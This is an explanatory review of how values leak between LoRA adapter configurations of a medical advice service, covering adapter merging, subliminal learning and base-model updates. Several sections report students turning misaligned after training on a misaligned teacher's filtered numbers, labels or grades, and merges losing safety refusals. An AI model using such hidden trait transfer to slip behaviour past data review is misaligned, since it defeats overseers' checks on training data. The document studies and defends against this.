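Zhang and colleagues conclude that merging in a safety adapter isn't enough where safety has to be reliable. They prefer to train each adapter on safety examples first and then on its task. With ordinary LoRA, the task training undid much of the safety training, especially when the task had about 170,000 examples. Allowing the task training to change only a tenth of the entries in LoRA's B matrix preserved the safety training much better. The third medical adviser would probably benefit if both original adapters had learned the same rules about suicide and drug interactions, because shared behaviour survives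 a merge best.

*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) describes another way trained restraint can weaken. Zou merged an adapter trained by continued pretraining on medical text with one trained to follow instructions. As the medical adapter's share grew, the merged model began to print its reasoning even when instructed not to. This could be dilution, because the instruction adapter lost whatever weight the medical adapter gained. The evidence is also weak. Zou reports a 3- to 15-fold increase, but that figure compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, not mixtures of the two, and the table cited for it covers models without any added adapter. The loss of refusals in the LoRI experiments makes the direction of the effect plausible, but its size is unknown.

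### Do orthogonal updates help?

Two updates that push in similar directions can cancel or exaggerate each other, so several methods try to make updates orthogonal (at right angles). Adapters don't become orthogonal on their own. In *LILAC*, a study from Adobe, Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between adapters they had trained separately, each to draw a particular person. On a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (complete overlap), the average was 0.106, compared with 0.020 for random adapters of the same size.

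The LoRI adapters in the table are one attempt to enforce orthogonality. Each has its own random A matrix, which stays frozen while B trains. Random directions in a large space are nearly always close to right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/64. In the concatenated merge, this greatly reduced the loss on code, from 28.5 points with ordinary LoRA to 1. It hardly helped refusals, which lost 6.2 points instead of 7.2, and mathematics did slightly worse. Aharon and colleagues tried an orthogonal-projection merge on their four adapters, and it scored only about 2 points higher on GSM8K than plain addition.

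Lupaşcu and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They trained adapters for eight people on one image-editing model, once with a constraint that made the updates orthogonal and once without. They then merged three people's adapters at a time and measured how often face-recognition software could identify each person in the resulting pictures. Before merging, the rate was 94 per cent. At rank 64, it was 36 per cent for the orthogonal merges and 43 per cent for the ordinary ones. The ordinary merges did better at all five ranks where both were possible, though sometimes only slightly. Applying the same orthogonal adapters one at a time, adding one person to the picture per pass, raised the rate to 50 per cent.

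Lupaşcu and colleagues promote that one-at-a-time method as an alternative to merging, so they had some interest in this result. They also quote earlier figures for an older image model, on which the orthogonal method lost nothing in merging. But a method without the orthogonality constraint also lost very little on that model, so orthogonality may not have been the reason.

In the earlier paper *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) separated orthogonality from its side effects. They made the adapters' corrections exactly orthogonal by randomly assigning each output coordinate to at most one adapter and switching the others off there. As a control, they switched coordinates off at random but allowed the adapters to overlap. They merged every pair of 30 image adapters and asked five people which pictures showed both subjects better. The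 judges preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7 per cent of cases, an advantage the researchers attribute to slightly better image quality. The judges preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3 per cent of cases.

Merging orthogonal adapters can still mix their behaviours, as the one-layer example shows. Its two adapters are orthogonal because adapter 1 changes only the first coordinate and adapter 2 only the second. Yet summing their products gives the output (3, 3), which matches neither configuration 1's (3, 2) nor configuration 2's (1, 3). Orthogonality keeps one correction from cancelling the other within a layer, but the next layer still receives the sum of both. In the medical service, one adapter makes the adviser more likely to send a user with a cough to a doctor, and the other makes it less likely. The merged adviser has to give one answer, even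 if the two updates are orthogonal.

### Weights chosen for each request

LoGo, the system in *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025), chooses a new mixture of adapters for each request, whereas a fixed merge uses the same mixture every time. LoGo first runs the prompt with all 260 adapters attached and measures how large a correction each one makes in the last layer. It then keeps the 20 with the largest corrections and weights each in proportion to its correction. The table compares average scores on Llama-3.1-8B.

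| Type of task | Top adapter alone | 20 adapters, equal weights | 20 adapters, LoGo weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 43.3 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Turning data into text | 40.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Answering factual questions | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 35.8 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

Weighting adapters by request beat equal weights on all five types of task, so merging 20 adapters does less harm when the irrelevant ones get little weight. Some harm remains, since the top adapter alone was clearly better than the merge on reasoning, and Lee and colleagues warn that adapters from the wrong subject can substantially lower performance. Their adapters also had different tasks rather than conflicting values. A question about a cold would probably produce a large correction from both the cautious and the blunt adapter,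 since both were trained on such questions. The size of the correction indicates which adapters are relevant to the subject, but not which adviser the user chose.

This kind of weighting can cause leakage, as can a router that picks the adapter with the largest activations. In the one-layer example, the correction lengths of 2 and 1 give adapters 1 and 2 weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If retraining doubles B₁, the lengths become 4 and 1, and the weights become 4/5 and 1/5. Adapter 2's contribution falls by 40 per cent, although neither adapter 2 nor the question has changed. Fixed weights avoid this problem because retraining adapter 1 changes only its part of the sum in each layer, even if later layers mix the parts.

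### Building the third adviser

The company would do better to train the third adviser on its own examples than to merge the other two advisers' adapters. Some examples could come from the existing training sets, with new ones for cases where the two advisers disagree. This takes a few hours of computing and some of the doctors' time, and later changes to the blunt adviser can't affect the third adviser's adapter.

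If the company merges the adapters anyway, it should multiply each adapter's two factors together before adding the results, rather than adding the factors separately. It should also try several mixing weights, because an equal mix may behave almost entirely like one of the two advisers. It should test both original advisers and each merged one on the same questions, and score referrals, emergencies and general misalignment separately, because a merged adviser that falls between the originals on referrals can still be worse than either at recognising an emergency.

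The company also needs to record how it made the merge: the hash of each original adapter, the weights, the merge rule and the scaling. Once it has retrained the blunt adapter, the files alone won't show which version went into the third adviser. With the record, the company can tell whether a fault found in an old blunt adapter might also be in the merge. Rebuilding the merge with a newer blunt adapter changes the third adviser, so the company should tell that adviser's users, even if it meant to change only the blunt adviser.

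## Training one configuration on another's outputs

A value can pass from one configuration to another even if nobody merges any weights. If the blunt adviser writes, labels or grades examples for the cautious adviser's next training run, the cautious adapter may learn bluntness from them.

The guarantee for separate adapters assumes that Aⱼ and Bⱼ stay the same. Retraining the cautious adviser replaces them with numbers that depend on its training set. If the blunt adviser helped produce that set, the new numbers also depend on Aᵢ and Bᵢ. This violates non-interference as Tiwari and colleagues define it, because a change in the blunt adviser's training data also changes the cautious adviser's answers.

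The effect can appear months after its cause. Suppose the company retrains the blunt adviser in March, and the cautious adviser's hashes and logits stay the same. In June it retrains the cautious adviser to update its advice on vaccines, using some text that the new blunt adviser wrote. The hashes now differ, but everyone expects that after retraining, so neither the hash check nor the logit check gives a warning.

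### How outputs reach another training set

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Companies use distillation because machine-written examples are cheap. They can also use it to transfer an adapter's behavior to a new base model. The company might ask the blunt adviser to draft practice answers, shorten answers that doctors wrote, choose the better of two drafts, or score the cautious adviser's attempts during reinforcement learning.

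Pooled conversation logs can have the same effect by accident. Suppose the company stores every conversation in one database and later trains the cautious adviser on those that users rated highly. If users like short, confident answers, many of the selected conversations will come from the blunt adviser. Nobody can separate the two advisers' answers afterwards unless the database stores which adapter produced each one.

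Some of this influence is visible. A reviewer who finds "it's only a cold, stay at home" in the cautious adviser's training set can delete it. Subliminal learning is harder to filter out, because the student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data with no visible sign of it.

### A preference for cats in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher is a language model with a system prompt telling it that it loves cats. It continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student is the same model without the prompt, fine-tuned on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats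 more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The teacher can also get its trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt, which is closer to the case of two adapters. The trait can also be harmful. According to Askin and colleagues, students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

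The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that it also disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each answer. The lists seem to carry traces of the teacher's particular weights, which affect a student only if its own weights are nearly the same. If the lists contained a message about cats in some general code, a different model should have been able to learn it too.

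### Why imitation pulls the student along

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀ and each takes one small training step. Zhang and Chen (2026) set out the core of the proof in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a physics paper that compares quantum and ordinary neural networks.

Let L be the loss on the teacher's own task, such as expressing a love of cats. The teacher's step changes its weights by Δ_T = −ε∇L, where ε is a small positive number. The student then trains on unrelated inputs to match the teacher's outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on those inputs with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ_T. One gradient step of size η on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

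Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

The inner product of the two changes is therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's. To the same approximation, the product is zero only if the teacher's step left the teacher's outputs on these inputs unchanged. Since Δ_T points down the slope of L, the student's step can't increase L and will usually reduce it, even though the student has seen no examples of the teacher's task.

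For example, suppose a layer has a single output, w·x. A referral question is x = (1, 0) and a request for numbers is x = (1, 1). Retraining the teacher on referrals changes w by (1, 0), which raises its output by 1 on both inputs. The student starts with the old w and imitates the teacher only on requests for numbers. Gradient descent adds multiples of (1, 1) to w until the student's output on those requests matches the teacher's, which takes a total change of (0.5, 0.5). This also raises the student's output on referral questions by 0.5, half as much as the teacher's rose.

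A student with a different base might represent the same request for numbers as (−1, 1). Gradient descent would change w by (−0.5, 0.5) to close the gap. The student would then match the teacher's numbers exactly, but its output on referral questions would fall by 0.5, moving away from the teacher's.

The theorem doesn't cover the thousands of steps that real training takes. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests training over many steps, using a small image network that Cloud and colleagues had also used. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026)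 explains that the extra outputs change during the teacher's training only because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs.

Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55 per cent of digits on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The gradients for imitation and for digit recognition had a positive cosine similarity on 78 per cent of steps, but the average was below 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that also improved digit recognition, the students imitated the extra outputs as well as before but recognised only 10 per cent of digits. A very small overlap between gradients can therefore have a large effect if it persists throughout training.

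Zhang and Chen found two limits on the transfer in networks of this kind. As the teacher moved further from the starting point, the student's score rose and then fell, because the approximation behind the theorem becomes less accurate with distance. The student also learned less from ordinary outputs than from extra ones. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that matched only the teacher's digit outputs acquired 41 per cent of the confusion in a small standard network and almost none in convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The amount of transfer therefore depends on how much of the network's internal computation the two tasks share.

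### When the teacher and student are adapters

Two adapters on one base model share W₀, but their A matrices usually start from different random values, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The following argument is an unpublished inference from the theorem's proof.

Let G be the gradient of the student's imitation loss with respect to a whole weight matrix. One step of full fine-tuning with learning rate η would change that matrix by −ηG. In a LoRA adapter, B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B, by −ηGAᵀ, which changes the layer's effective weights by −ηGAᵀA. The imitation loss changes by about −η‖GAᵀ‖², which is never positive, so the student still moves towards the teacher's outputs on the training data. But the factor AᵀA can change the update's direction enough to make its inner product with the teacher's update negative.

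Suppose the layer in the last example gets a rank-1 adapter, where A is a row of two numbers and B is a single number. Only B is trained. The teacher has A = (1, 0) and learns B = 1, which changes w by (1, 0) as before. A student with the same A also learns B = 1 from the requests for numbers, so it acquires the teacher's full change on referrals. A student with A = (−1, 2) learns B = 1 too, because its A also gives 1 for the input (1, 1). It reproduces the numbers exactly, but its w changes by (−1, 2), so its output on referral questions falls by 1.

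Such reversals should be uncommon. If the entries of A are independent random numbers with mean zero, the average of AᵀA over many draws is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the student's first step points, on average, in the same direction as in full fine-tuning. When teacher and student start from different random A matrices, the student's step therefore still tends to align with the teacher's, though alignment is no longer guaranteed. This is consistent with the experiments in which prompted teachers, which have no adapter and so no A to share, still influence students that train one.

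Adapters may also unintentionally start with the same weights. A training script with a fixed random seed can give every adapter the same initial A, and a company may create a new adapter by copying an old one. The theorem then applies directly to A and B, at least for one small step of plain gradient descent. Giving each adapter its own seed is easy, but the company shouldn't expect it to prevent subliminal learning.

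### Rank, prompts and the word "artifact"

Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, most of them on Qwen2.5-7B, to find out when subliminal learning occurs. They trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers, then asked it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's favourite animal when the student had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing.

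| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Preferences transfer most strongly at a middle LoRA rank and not at all at the extremes. When all of a student's weights were trained, it didn't acquire the preferences. The best rank varies with the animal, so Cloud and colleagues, who used rank 8, missed several preferences that transfer well at higher ranks. Preferences for a few animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer at any rank. Generating a new set of numbers from the same teacher changed the results much more than retraining on the same set, so one harmless set is weak evidence that the teacher's next set will be harmless.

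The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. At rank 32, the student that named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers did so in 12.9 per cent when tested with an empty system prompt. When the prompt introduced it as ChatGPT, the figure was 19.9 per cent, but that prompt seems to favour wolves regardless of training, since students trained with an empty prompt named wolves 18.8 per cent of the time under it. At rank 8, training and testing with the ChatGPT prompt gave 97.9 per cent for wolves and 0.6 per cent for cats.

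Much of the trained preference depended on how the adapter processed the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, another case where behaviour depended on prompt tokens. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. But transfer was strongest when the system prompt was the same in training and in use. Operators normally train a configuration with the system prompt it will use in service, so the cautious adviser would meet that condition even if nobody planned it.

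*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) reports the same contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning on three models, including Qwen2.5-7B. It proposes that the teacher's system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's outputs teaches the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the direction to a teacher without the prompt, its students acquired the trait. The student also learned the direction under full fine-tuning, but more weakly and less consistently, which may be why no preference appeared.

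The word "artifact" is fair if it means that the effect depends on the training method. It would be misleading if it meant that only LoRA can produce the effect, because the digit experiments trained every weight in the network. The strong results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models. The results fit the theory if the service uses LoRA, but the theory fails for large models if it uses full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which method it uses.

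It is also unclear whether the transfer depends on the optimizer. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent didn't transfer the trait in language models. Nief and colleagues found that it worked about as well as the usual adaptive optimizer, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce such a result.

If subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, it will occur in systems with one LoRA adapter per configuration, so their operators should still be concerned. Changing the rank to avoid it would be risky, because the most dangerous rank differs from trait to trait and nobody has measured it for referral habits.

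### Labelling and grading

The number experiments all use a teacher that writes the training data. Askin and colleagues also tested teachers that label or grade. They made teachers by training models on bad advice or bad critiques in medicine or sport, and each student started from the original, aligned model. The teacher could take part in one of three ways:

- It wrote answers, and the student trained on the text.
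- It wrote answers and also labelled every position in them with its probabilities for all possible next tokens, which the student learned to match.
- It graded answers that the student wrote. For each token in the answer, the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given that token, and training favoured tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did.

The training prompts were either harmless general requests or mathematics problems. A separate model removed any of the teacher's answers to the general requests that looked misaligned. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B students when tested on advice and critiques in medicine and sport. The original model scored 6.7 per cent and the teachers averaged 83.3 per cent.

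| The teacher's part | General requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Writing answers and labelling every position | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Grading the student's answers | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The teacher transferred more misalignment by grading the student's answers than by writing answers for it when the prompts were general requests, even though the graded student never trained on the teacher's text. In a test on Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, discarding 15 to 20 per cent of its answers, and it still became just as misaligned. This suggests that the transfer did not depend on the grader rewarding the student's own occasional bad answers.

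Some misalignment may have got past the filter in the general answers, since subtly poor advice can look acceptable. This is less of a concern for the mathematics results. In one test, the teacher only supplied its probabilities on the official correct solutions, which contain no bad advice, and the students still gave misaligned answers 21.8 per cent of the time.

Askin and colleagues also used one model to write the text and another to label it. With Qwen3-14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring labelled answers from a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student then gave misaligned answers to 61.5 per cent of medical tutoring questions. When the two models swapped roles, the figure was 5.0 per cent. The student picked up the labeller's kind of misalignment, while the choice of text mainly affected how much transferred.

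Logging only the author of each training answer is therefore not enough for the medical service if another configuration supplied token probabilities for that answer. Aligned teachers also restored misaligned students to nearly their original behaviour, so a cautious adviser that grades the blunt one's answers could undo the new referral rule.

Many graders return one score per answer, or a preference between two answers, rather than a probability for every token. This gives the student far less information, so a hidden trait would probably transfer more slowly. The visible effect could still be strong, because a blunt grader will presumably score blunt answers higher. Nobody seems to have measured subliminal learning from preference labels or from pooled logs. The nearest evidence comes from Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues. According to Blank and colleagues, that team chose a subset of an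 existing dataset so that training on it gave a student a bias absent from the original data. The selection was deliberate, but it shows that choosing among existing examples can transmit a trait.

### Related values can cross instead

A test for the exact trait that the teacher has may miss what the student learned. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied such near misses systematically. They gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities, and trained rank-8 students on the teachers' outputs, which included numbers, chemical symbols, school mathematics solutions and Python code. They then measured how much the student's probability of naming each of the 30 options had risen, using

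SL(z, z′) = average of log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

where z is the teacher's trait, z′ is the student's possible answer, and the average is over ten questions. If the probability of "green" rises from 2 to 4 per cent, SL is log 2, or about 0.69. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent gives the same figure, so a large gain doesn't always change what the student usually says.

In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A teacher that loved emerald, for example, could raise "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's trait still gained the most in about one case out of four, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. The gains also clustered among similar options, such as colours of the same hue or cities in the same region. Early in training, students shifted towards a group of related traits, and the transfer became more specific later.

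A change in the number of referrals may therefore be the wrong thing to look for after the cautious adviser has trained on the blunt adviser's outputs. The cautious adviser might still refer as many people to a doctor but suggest follow-up calls or mention side effects less often. The company should test for several related habits. The size of this risk is unknown, because favourite colours are much simpler than medical judgement and all the students had the same base model as their teachers.

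Blank and colleagues' mechanism suggests a way to estimate which traits will transfer. They measured the average shift that each of 16 animal prompts caused in a model's activations, then added that shift to the model without the prompt. Preferences for animals whose shift changed the model's stated preference generally transferred to students, while preferences for the four animals whose shift had no effect did not. Zhao and Zhong found that results from a similar test correlated with their whole table of gains, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81 in twelve settings.

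The company could compute the average difference in activations between its two advisers and add it to the cautious adviser's activations. If referrals then fall, the company has a strong reason to keep the blunt adviser's outputs out of the cautious adviser's training data. If they don't, the risk is lower but not zero. The peacock's shift strongly affected Qwen's preference, but students acquired that preference only after ten passes through the data, not after two.

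### Keeping the blunt adviser out of the data

Reading the training examples or filtering them by subject can remove visible bluntness, but a hidden trait may remain. Askin and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning in which models learned to cheat on their tests. Removing the episodes with cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed. Deleting every conversation about colds from the blunt adviser's logs might fail in the same way.

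The most reliable control is data provenance, a record of which configuration and version wrote, edited, selected, labelled or graded each example. The company can then exclude every example the blunt adviser handled from the cautious adviser's training set. It has to create the record at the time, because a year later nobody can tell that a list of numbers or a tidy summary came from the blunt adviser. The record also has to cover intermediate models. If a summariser was trained on the blunt adviser's outputs and then wrote notes for the cautious adviser, the record for those notes should list the blunt adviser as a source.

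Provenance records can't catch every output of the blunt adviser, because a contractor may use it to draft answers without mentioning it, and a doctor may paste one of its replies into an example. When the company needs a model to write or grade examples for the cautious adviser, an earlier version of the cautious adviser is a sensible choice, because any hidden trait it passes on is probably already in the version people use.

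The company could also use a teacher with a different base model, since subliminal learning mostly fails across bases. Blank and colleagues tested part of the reason for this, using activation shifts for ten animals and emotions. A model's own shift helped it predict number lists written under the corresponding prompt. But for OLMo, another open-weight model, its shifts made it worse at predicting lists from Qwen. Shifts did help between two versions of OLMo, one trained for ordinary conversation and one for extended reasoning. So the company should choose a teacher from a different model family, not another fine-tuned version of its own base.

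Using a teacher from another model family blocks only the hidden part of the transfer. That teacher can still write dismissive advice, which the cautious adviser will learn by ordinary imitation. The teacher would also introduce its own values, so the doctors would still have to review its answers.

Having a neutral model paraphrase the teacher's text may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites work in which paraphrasing destroyed the hidden signal, while Askin and colleagues cite two studies in which paraphrased data transmitted traits. The results may differ because a neutral paraphraser replaces the teacher's choice of words, whereas a teacher that paraphrases someone else's text adds its own. If so, letting the blunt adviser shorten the doctors' answers would be risky even if it kept every medical fact.

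Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced subliminal learning to divergent tokens, the positions in the data where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappeared when training ignored those positions. To apply this, the company would run each text through both advisers and compare their most probable next token at every position. If the text so far is "417, 532," and the blunt adviser would continue with 6 while the cautious one would continue with 8, the training loss skips the next position, so the student still reads the token there but doesn't learn to produce it.

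Masking works best where the text has nothing to do with the trait. In medical answers the advisers will often choose different words, and some of those words carry the advice that the company wants the cautious adviser to learn. Masking also requires a suitable comparison model. Comparing only the top choices can miss differences in probability, which matter most when the teacher labels or grades, because the student then learns from the probabilities. The published success is with preferences such as favourite animals, so the company would need to test whether masking works for referrals.

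Changes to the training procedure are less well supported. Liminal training, which keeps the student close to its base at first and then gradually loosens the constraint, had reduced subliminal learning in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, it lowered the final score only from 55 to 49 per cent, because the student caught up as the constraint weakened. Removing the part of each training step that pushes the student toward the unwanted trait worked much better, but it requires examples that measure the trait. The company has such examples for referrals, but not for a related habit that nobody has thought to test.

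## Changing the base model under existing adapters

Apart from the mistake of folding an adapter into the shared base, the base model has stayed the same in everything discussed so far. But base models are replaced often. Chen and colleagues report that Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. Their study of personal adapters on phones measures the effects of such a change.

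The guarantee depends mainly on the base model staying fixed. Configuration j computes f(prompt; W₀ + BⱼAⱼ), so replacing W₀ changes every configuration, even though every adapter file keeps its hash. If the company updates the base to improve the blunt adviser, the effect on the cautious adviser is leakage. If it updates the base to improve both advisers, the effect isn't leakage, but the company still can't tell the cautious adviser's users that nothing has changed.

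### How the change reaches each configuration

Suppose an update changes one layer's matrix from W₀ to W₀ + D. It has usually changed the earlier layers as well, so this layer's input moves from x to x′. If the adapter BA stays as it was, the layer's output changes by

Dx′ + (W₀ + BA)(x′ − x)

The term Dx′ is the direct effect of the new weights, which every configuration gets. The other term is the indirect effect, which is the shift in the input multiplied by the old layer's weights, including the adapter, so its size and direction depend on the adapter.

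In the one-layer example, suppose D adds half of the first input coordinate to the second output coordinate. The input is still (1, 2), so D adds (0, 0.5) in both configurations. Configuration 1's output goes from (3, 2) to (3, 2.5), and configuration 2's from (1, 3) to (1, 3.5). The indirect effect appears when these outputs pass through a second layer with the same adapters and an unchanged base matrix. Configuration 1's output from that layer goes from (5, 2) to (5.5, 2.5), because adapter 1 copies the extra half into the first coordinate. Configuration 2's goes from (1, 4) to (1, 4.5). After two layers, the same update has shifted the outputs in different directions, by (0.5, 0.5) in configuration 1 and (0, 0.5) in configuration 2.

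An ordinary adapter can't undo this exactly. To match the old base with its adapter, the new adapter's update would have to equal BA − D. Training all of a model's weights normally changes each matrix along far more than 16 directions, so no rank-16 adapter can equal BA − D. Storing D in full takes as much space as storing the old matrix. If the company wants the cautious adviser to stay exactly the same, it has to keep the old base.

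### Refreshes, new generations and quantization

A refresh is further training of the same architecture. Qwen3-4B and its successor Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 both have 36 layers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so an adapter for the old model loads on the new one without an error. A refresh is easy to mishandle because the server starts normally and its answers look normal.

A new model generation changes the architecture. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers of ordinary attention. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers, 18 of which use linear attention and lack the matrices that the old adapter modified. The vocabulary also grows to 248,320 tokens, and existing words get new token IDs. The old adapter can't load, so the failure is obvious. Transferring only the parts that fit helps little. Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini have the same number of layers, and some of their matrices have the same shape. When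 Chen and colleagues copied only the matching parts of personal adapters, accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points over the new base with no adapter.

Quantization rounds the base weights to fewer bits, so D is the rounding error. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1.27. With 8 bits the stored values can be 0.01 apart, so a weight of 0.503 becomes 0.50. With 4 bits they are about 0.18 apart, and the same weight becomes about 0.54.

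Quantizing the base model to 8 bits seems to have a small effect. Chen and colleagues trained personal adapters on graphics processors with 16-bit weights, then ran them on phones that stored most base weights in 8 bits. For 24 of these adapters, the mean KL divergence between the label probabilities on the phone and the originals was at most 0.0022. *Alteron* (2026) describes a pilot of a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers. The tool flagged 16 behavioural regressions across three kinds of update. Only one followed quantization, while distillation produced the most.

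In both tests, the model chose among a few labels. In a long medical answer, a small difference has many more chances to change the text. 4-bit weights also have much larger errors. The company should test each adapter on the quantized model it will serve.

### A copied adapter after a refresh

Chen and colleagues tested the Qwen3-4B refresh on film tags. The model had to predict which of 15 tags a particular user would give a film, based on the film's description. The 19 users had between 92 and 251 films each. For each user, they trained a rank-16 adapter on three quarters of that user's films and tested it on the rest, rotating the quarters so that each film was tested once. Tags such as "dark comedy" and "violence" partly reflect taste, so the task comes closer to measuring a value than most benchmarks do.

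When the researchers loaded the old adapters on the refreshed base, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points from about 59 per cent, and 18 of the 19 users got worse predictions. The new model also gave wrong answers to 23 per cent of the items the old one had answered correctly.

This last figure is the negative flip rate. It can be much higher than the fall in accuracy, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones in the average. Out of 100 films, the old model tagged about 59 correctly. The copied adapter got roughly 14 of those wrong and about 6 of the others right.

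Studies calculate the rate in different ways. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before an update and gets 12 of those 60 wrong afterwards. Chen and colleagues divide the 12 by 60, which gives a rate of 20 per cent. An older definition divides by all 100 questions, which gives 12 per cent.

Retraining the adapter doesn't remove the flips. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Llama 1 and Llama 2, which are now obsolete, by training adapters on both for the same task with the same procedure. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent. Yet 10.3 per cent of all questions went from right to wrong, or about 14 per cent of those the Llama 1 version had answered correctly.

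Echterhoff and colleagues reduced these flips by 40 per cent with a compatibility adapter. It starts as a copy of the new task adapter and is trained further to match the new model's probabilities at each token where the adapter's own prediction is right, and the old model's where it is wrong. The method made little difference when the new base was much better than the old one. They warned that it might carry over the old model's biases, but did not test for this.

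Some of the flips come from retraining itself. Chen and colleagues ran some of their training twice with identical settings, and accuracy for the same user and test films differed by 2 to 3 points on average. Retraining the cautious adapter on its old base would therefore flip some answers too. The company should measure how often this happens before it attributes all the flips to the new base.

### Teaching a new adapter with the old model

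Heirloom, the system that Chen and colleagues built, transfers behaviour instead of weights. The old base with the user's old adapter acts as the teacher. It reads film descriptions stored on the phone and records a probability for each of the 15 tags. The phone then unloads the old base, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities, by minimizing

KL( p_teacher ‖ p_student )

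averaged over the descriptions. Because both models can express the same 15 tags, it doesn't matter that their vocabularies differ. The phone needs the descriptions but not the user's original tags, which it may have deleted for privacy. The new adapter starts from the vendor's adapter for the new base, which has learned the task but nothing about the user.

The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the negative flip rate.

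| Method | Qwen3-4B refresh | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old adapter copied | −7.2 / 23% | – | – | – |
| Vendor's new adapter only | −14.3 / 37% | −15.4 / 47% | −12.1 / 38% | −13.7 / 38% |
| Retraining on the user's tags | −0.5 / 17% | +2.4 / 21% | +2.3 / 15% | +0.1 / 17% |
| Heirloom with stored descriptions | −0.8 / 13% | +1.9 / 14% | +0.6 / 15% | −0.3 / 13% |

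Distillation kept the old accuracy in all four cases, and in three of them it flipped fewer correct answers than retraining did. But at least 13 per cent of the previously correct answers still changed, so the company couldn't honestly say that an adviser moved this way was unchanged.

The personal teacher was essential. When the old base with the vendor's general adapter was the teacher instead, accuracy on the three new generations ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below that of the old personal model. Training on only the teacher's top tag, rather than its probabilities, lowered accuracy by another 1.8 to 3.3 points.

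Heirloom keeps the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers, whereas retraining on the user's tags fixes more of the mistakes. The company may want the cautious adviser copied this closely, since users chose its habits and not just its accuracy. Close copying is a drawback if some of those habits are faults.

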